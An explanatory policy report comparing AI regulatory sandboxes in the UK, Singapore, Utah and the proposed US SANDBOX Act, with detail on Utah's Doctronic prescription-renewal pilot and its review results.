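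The waivers need an Act of Parliament, and progress has been slow. The King's Speech in May 2026 announced a Regulating for Growth Bill containing the sandbox powers. In July the government wrote in a guide for companies, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), that it "will seek" the powers. In September the chancellor, John Healey, promised they would be ready to use in 2027 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). By early December there was no sign that ministers had introduced the bill, so no company can yet obtain a Growth Lab waiver.

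Even with an Act in place, the process may not be quick. Under the July guide, the government identifies a legal barrier and legislates for a sandbox before businesses apply to join it. A start-up facing a barrier that ministers have not already chosen to address would have to persuade them to make new secondary legislation, and then wait for it.

### Support and objections

Industry has welcomed both versions. DSIT reports that 60% of businesses answering an earlier call for evidence described regulation as a barrier to adopting AI, though companies with a complaint are the most likely to answer. At the advisory launch, Sue Bence of the AI-based law firm Farringdon said that the best opportunities are often at the edges of existing rules and that innovators need to test them alongside a regulator. Genie AI, which sells legal software, and the law firm Shoosmiths praised the clearer, joined-up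 guidance. The government's own press release quoted all three, and none of them asked for a particular law to be suspended.

The most basic objection concerns accountability. When a named professional must answer for a scan, patients know whom to complain about and the regulator can strike that person off. If a pilot removes that person, the patient can still sue, but may have to work out whether the hospital, the software company or whoever approved the trial was at fault. The Legal Services Board has found that consumers are open to AI in legal services but that their trust depends on safeguards, transparency and accountability. A sandbox licence could address this concern by naming the liable body before the trial starts. The July guide promises to set out "clear responsibilities" upfront but does not specify who will hold them.

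Parliamentary scrutiny is a separate worry. British lawyers call a power to change Acts by ministerial order a Henry VIII power, and Parliament has long been suspicious of them because an order gets far less debate than a bill. The call for evidence acknowledged this and asked whether a successful pilot would justify a faster route to permanent change and what part Parliament should play. The faster route is easier to justify if Parliament sees good evidence from the pilot and if someone other than the ministers who promoted it decides whether it succeeded. Nothing published so far gives that decision to anyone independent.

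The plans contain little about people who are affected by a trial but did not apply to join the sandbox, such as patients or pedestrians. The July guide lists time limits, monitoring and the power to stop a test, but doesn't explain whether these people would be told about a trial, could refuse to take part, or would receive compensation without going to court. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, brought up the workplace in its *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025). The charity's own sandbox project is meant to test possible regulation before it becomes law. Sandboxes usually test whether a company could do without an existing protection, but a trial in this project could just as easily show that workers need an extra one.

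It is unclear how widely respondents shared these concerns. DSIT promised to publish a summary of the responses, but when asked in a parliamentary question in May whether DSIT would publish its own response, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said only that the evidence would inform policy, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament. The questionnaire was also a poor measure of opinion, because it asked how much easier the Lab would make it to develop or adopt AI and offered no option for "harder".

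None of this is specifically about the most advanced models. In the same Lords exchange, Lord Hunt asked about losing control of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd replied that the Growth Lab was separate from that question and pointed to the AI Security Institute's testing.

### The AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) already runs an AI sandbox, the AI Airlock, for software that may count as a medical device. The agency uses it to explore how medical device law should apply to AI, without suspending that law.

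The second phase included TORTUS, one of the "ambient voice" tools that listen to a consultation and draft clinical notes for the clinician to check. A tool that only takes dictation may not be a medical device, but it may become one if it begins to influence diagnosis or treatment. More complex functions put it in a higher risk class, which requires more evidence from the manufacturer. TORTUS was in class I, the lowest. These boundaries are hard to enforce when a tool uses a language model, because an update intended to improve summaries could also lead the tool to suggest a diagnosis.

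The MHRA and the developers therefore set out to examine updates as one of their main subjects. Device regulation works most easily when a product does not change after the manufacturer has assessed it. If every new version needed a full review, patients might be left with an inferior model for months, but if none did, a faulty update could reach thousands of consultations overnight. DSIT described this work while it was still under way, so it reported the questions but no results. There is no good evidence yet that the Airlock has changed a rule or brought a product to patients sooner.

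The MHRA has since extended the programme to mental health, a harder area. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), published on 23 November, invited applications for a round run with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth using. NICE's involvement matters commercially because a product can be legal and still find no buyer in the NHS. The round is part of a programme funded by the Wellcome charity and will also involve clinicians and people with experience of mental illness.

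In research that the MHRA cites, 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health. Device law may cover a chatbot with a medical purpose, but not others. A company could therefore face very different duties depending on whether it offers much the same conversation as "therapy" or as "companionship". The sandbox can help a developer that accepts it is making a medical product. It is less useful for the general-purpose chatbots that many people use instead, because their makers have little reason to apply.

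### Singapore's assurance sandbox

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox introduces companies to private firms that can test their AI products. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms, runs the sandbox with the AI Verify Foundation, which develops AI testing tools. The sandbox grew out of a pilot that began in February 2025 and had paired 17 companies deploying AI with 16 specialist testers by May.

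IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* accepts only applications built on generative AI and does not test the underlying models. A hospital could enter its chatbot, but the sandbox would not test, for example, whether the language model inside it could help someone build weapons. The application must be in use or intended for use, and testing it must teach the organisers something new.

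For example, a hospital might apply with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about drug doses. The organisers introduce the hospital to testers, and it hires one on commercial terms to run the tests, which IMDA never does itself. The hospital and the tester then decide which risks matter. IMDA's voluntary "starter kit" suggests four to begin with: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and prompts designed to make the system misbehave. The obvious danger for this chatbot is a wrong dose, so the tester might write several hundred dosing questions, have senior doctors agree the correct answers, and set the error rate above which the hospital should not use the tool.

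The pair has three months to finish testing and write a case study, which the organisers publish. It covers the system's design, the risks, the methods and metrics, the difficulties and the effort involved. The test results stay confidential between the two companies, and IMDA sees them only if one of the companies asks to share them. Other regulators may observe unless a participant refuses.

The sandbox does not waive any rules, and breaking an industry regulation is one of the risks participants are told to consider. It also does not certify anything, and any regulators that take part are not expected to give legal certainty. Companies do leave with a better idea of whether they meet their existing obligations.

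The testers' main lesson was that choosing a test is harder than running it. On the sandbox's website, the AI Verify Foundation quotes Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, who found it easy to compute the numbers but hard to know which tests to run and how to interpret them. Matthew Dodgson of PwC found that technical accuracy was not enough, because businesses also judged outputs against their own, often subjective, standards. Yifan Jia of AIDX Tech said that safety means different things in healthcare and in finance. These lessons support the decision to test applications separately, because a model can score well even when a hospital has connected it to the wrong guidelines. However, these firms sell testing, so they have an interest in it being difficult.

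By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 "geographies", according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*, and the website showed the same numbers at the start of December. The total probably includes the pilot, since the pilot's 17 case studies and the latest group's 13 add up to 30. That is modest growth. The new cases include a dosing and treatment chatbot at Changi General Hospital, an AI hiring agent, and MangaChat, which offers emotional support to children and young people. In Britain a product like MangaChat could be a candidate for the mental health Airlock, where the device regulator would examine it. In Singapore a private firm tested it, and the public can read how the test was done but not how well MangaChat performed.

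That arrangement depends heavily on the testers, whom the deployers choose and may also pay, so they have the same conflict of interest as company auditors. On 18 May 2026 Singapore announced an AI Tester Accreditation Programme to recognise competent testing firms and set out what good testing looks like. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro, a testing firm in the sandbox, had suggested formal accreditation to make tests more consistent. Accreditation can screen out incompetent testers, but competent ones may still hesitate to report bad results to a client.

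### Why Singapore wants a sandbox with so little to waive

A Singaporean company may be legally free to launch a customer service chatbot but hold back because it cannot tell whether the chatbot will invent a refund policy or reveal another customer's address. A tester could help with this problem in a way that a regulatory waiver would not. IMDA therefore treats the lack of testing skills as the barrier to adoption. Its sandbox offers companies guidance and introductions to testers, and it plans to provide partial funding.

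The other aims are longer-term. IMDA wants the case studies to feed into technical standards for testing, and it asks participants to explain which parts of the starter kit they found irrelevant. If Singapore ever makes testing compulsory, it will already have seen what tests cost and where they fail. Singapore also wants an industry that sells AI testing, and one criterion for the planned funding is that the tests be conducted there.

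Singapore also offers waivers, through a separate Pro-Enterprise Sandbox. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* reports that the British government cited this sandbox as a model for its own planned powers. Because waivers are handled separately, a company that wants a test need not ask for an exemption.

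## Utah's sandbox and the proposed federal one

Utah already grants the kind of waivers that British ministers are still seeking the power to offer. Since January 2026, an AI system there has handled prescription renewals, a task the law reserves for licensed professionals. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has proposed a federal sandbox with longer waivers and fewer ways for regulators to refuse them.

### What the Utah Act allows

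Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the state's commerce department. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), amended in 2026, lets the office sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with a company and the agency that regulates its activity. The agreement lets the company use an AI product despite a state law or rule that would otherwise restrict it. It can also lower the fines for a breach, or give the company time to fix one before a penalty applies. The office cannot grant this relief unless the head of the regulating agency also signs.

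An applicant must show that it has the expertise to run the test and enough money to meet its obligations. It also needs a plan for monitoring risks, a test of suitably limited size, and a product whose benefits to consumers "may outweigh" the risks of lighter enforcement. Requiring only that the benefits "may" outweigh the risks is a low bar, but a sensible one for a programme meant to find out whether the benefits are real.

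Each agreement must specify the limits on use (such as the number of users or the geographic area), the safeguards, the relief granted, what the company must tell consumers, and what it must report. The office must audit the company regularly and may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time, for a maximum of three years. Every year the office reports its findings to a legislative committee and recommends changes in the law.

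The amended Act also allows a joint interpretation agreement, in which the company, the office and the agency settle how an unclear rule applies to a product. This suits a company whose product may already be legal. The agreement gives the company written assurance, which the UK's advisory lab does not provide.

Utah can relax only its own law, so a company could comply with its agreement and still break a federal rule. The programme may also need another vote to continue. Legislators postponed the Act's expiry date in 2025, according to Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), but the chapter itself does not include the date.

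### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient whose blood-pressure prescription has run out can go to the website of Doctronic, a health technology company, prove her identity and photograph the pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers raise no concern, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a blog about medicine and AI.

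The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a prescription renewal. It also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient.

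That second promise matters because every renewal carries a physician's name. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents the name as a guarantee that someone is accountable, and adds that the licensing standards for these professionals "are untouched". The standards may be unchanged, but the division has agreed not to enforce some of them. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies.

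The agreement lists 192 drugs, although press reports put the number at 190 or 191. They include vitamins, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

Under the original plan, physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every decision afterwards, and from then on they would review a monthly sample of 5–10%. The state later changed the first phase to require 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medicines, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 renewals of common blood-pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. If the groups match the nine drug classes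 in the agreement, Doctronic will need 2,250 filled prescriptions to complete the first phase for all of them.

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still checking every renewal in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both give the percentages.

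| Out of 100 requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| – first physician agreed | 66 |
| – first physician wanted more information | 6 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28 |
| – physician agreed that this was right | 19 |
| – physician found the AI overly cautious | 9 |

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was appropriate. That left about 2 of the 72 recommended renewals without either physician's support. The 97% agreement rate that Doctronic advertises comes from this second review.

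The 91% is the better figure because counting a renewal as correct if either of two physicians accepts it can only raise the score, and nothing indicates that the 66 agreed cases got a similar second look. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI had failed to ask about.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. The closest figure covers a longer period, January to September. Nonalgorithmic cites company data, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the May results. The 72% may exclude requests that stopped early, for example because the patient could not prove her identity or the drug was not on the list.

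Doctronic also reports no adverse events. Even if 600 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1 in 200, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. And as long as a physician approves each renewal in advance, a clean record cannot show how safe the AI would be alone.

About three months in, Utah's Office of AI Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned round-the-clock service and support in several languages as benefits. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

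### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the state on regulating doctors, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Their medical argument was that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may spend years on the wrong treatment.

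The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since it was prescribed. Doctronic asks about new conditions and symptoms, but a patient may not know about the ulcer or think to mention it. A doctor may miss it too, since clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, as Doctronic points out. A fair evaluation would therefore compare Doctronic's renewals with the way doctors actually handle them, but the published results do not include that comparison.

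The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that practising clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. Physician approval answers the demand for immediate suspension but not the underlying objection, because the pilot is meant to reach a stage where most renewals are issued without a physician checking them first. The American College of Physicians made that distinction when it objected to renewals that no physician reviews at the time they are issued.

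Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, supported suspension in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The main evidence in Doctronic's application was the company's own study of 500 telehealth visits, in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether an existing prescription is still safe.

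Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors and Doctronic both have an interest in who does the work, but that doesn't settle whether the blood thinner is safe to renew.

It is also unclear whether the pilot is legal under federal law. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts think Doctronic's system falls into that category. The company treats its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it will mostly not intervene, but a change in federal policy could end the pilot even if it is going well.

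### More pilots and outside evaluators

The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. Utah also recruited an advisory network whose members include Michelle Mello of Stanford, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the board. Mello had criticised the Doctronic contract for leaving the company's accountability unclear. In the slides, the state also asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

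In October 2026 the office announced agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three of the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The uses include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Acne care goes further than Doctronic's pilot because the AI has to make the first diagnosis itself.

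The safeguards are stricter too. Nolla Health's acne system may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and only to adults who are not pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To leave that stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. Doctronic's original agreement listed what to measure but set no minimum score. The office will also send new proposals to outside evaluators, and it now describes malpractice insurance covering AI as a requirement. Doctronic's 2025 agreement did not mention insurance.

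Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October. Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running on 1 December, so the office has presumably extended it.

### The draft clinical AI law

On 24 November the office published draft legislation for the 2027 session, written with Representative Dave Shallenberger. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to. Directive systems act under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterward. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

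The draft counts review as meaningful only if a provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect and has the authority to reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many cases to judge properly doesn't count. By that standard, Doctronic's second and third phases would involve no meaningful review.

A company could legally run a directive or autonomous system, but only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Act limits these agreements to three years. After that, even a company whose autonomous system had performed well would have to put clinicians back in charge or stop, unless legislators changed the limit or created a permanent licence. The office has considered longer-term options, including a licence modelled on a doctor's, with training and a supervised "digital residency". Legislators in Iowa and Idaho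 have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

The draft is tougher on liability than the Doctronic agreement. Anyone who controls a system that acts before clinician review, including the developer, would count as a health care provider and could face a malpractice claim. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability. This would largely answer Mello's criticism. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as "not set in stone".

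### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandbox frameworks, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and the Associated Press reports that Wyoming waives rules for AI. None of these states can waive federal regulations, which cover much of banking, aviation and vehicle safety. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to allow waivers of federal rules.

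Under the proposed SANDBOX Act, a company would name the federal regulation it wanted to escape and explain how it would reduce foreseeable risks. The agency responsible for that regulation would then decide whether to grant a waiver. A waiver would last up to two years, and the company could request four renewals, for up to ten years in total (Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would have the final say. If the agency did not act within 90 days, the company would get its waiver automatically, according to Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*.

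Each year the White House office would also recommend regulations for Congress to repeal or amend. Congress could adopt these changes by simple majorities, without facing a Senate filibuster or a long wait in committee.

The bill could not suspend a statute, a state law or a consumer's existing right to sue, limits that its critics sometimes overlook. Kraus mentions that the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they rejected an applicant, because some AI models are hard to interpret. A waiver would not fully achieve this, because a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires lenders to give reasons. The British plan would go further by letting ministers modify Acts of Parliament.

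Supporters argue that the United States needs faster AI development to stay ahead of China, and that delay harms people. Cruz cites AI diagnostic tools that help stroke patients recover. Kraus thinks a better argument, which Cruz seldom makes, is that many rules don't fit the technology, such as transport regulations that assume a human driver. But that is a reason to write new standards for driverless vehicles as well as to lift the old ones, and the bill does not favour rewriting a rule over repealing it.

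Public Citizen objects that companies could test unsafe products on the public while avoiding safety rules. It also argues that the industry's high valuations show that regulation is not holding it back. That is weak evidence, because a rich industry can still face a foolish rule. The group's objections to the procedure are more persuasive. A deadline stops an agency from blocking an application by ignoring it, but with automatic approval, a product could reach the public unassessed because the agency was short-staffed. Cruz could have kept the deadline and sent overdue applications to the White House office for a decision.

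The override is a larger departure from Utah's model. In Utah, the agency that enforces a rule must agree to waive it, and the sandbox office cannot overrule a refusal. Cruz's bill would allow a regulator's refusal to be overridden, but not its approval. The ten-year limit also makes the waiver harder to call an experiment. Two years may be enough to learn whether a product is safe, whereas ten would give a company much of the lasting relief that backers of Freedom Cities want, without requiring it to move.

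By early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress had passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Cruz would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so his party will not control the committee that handles it.
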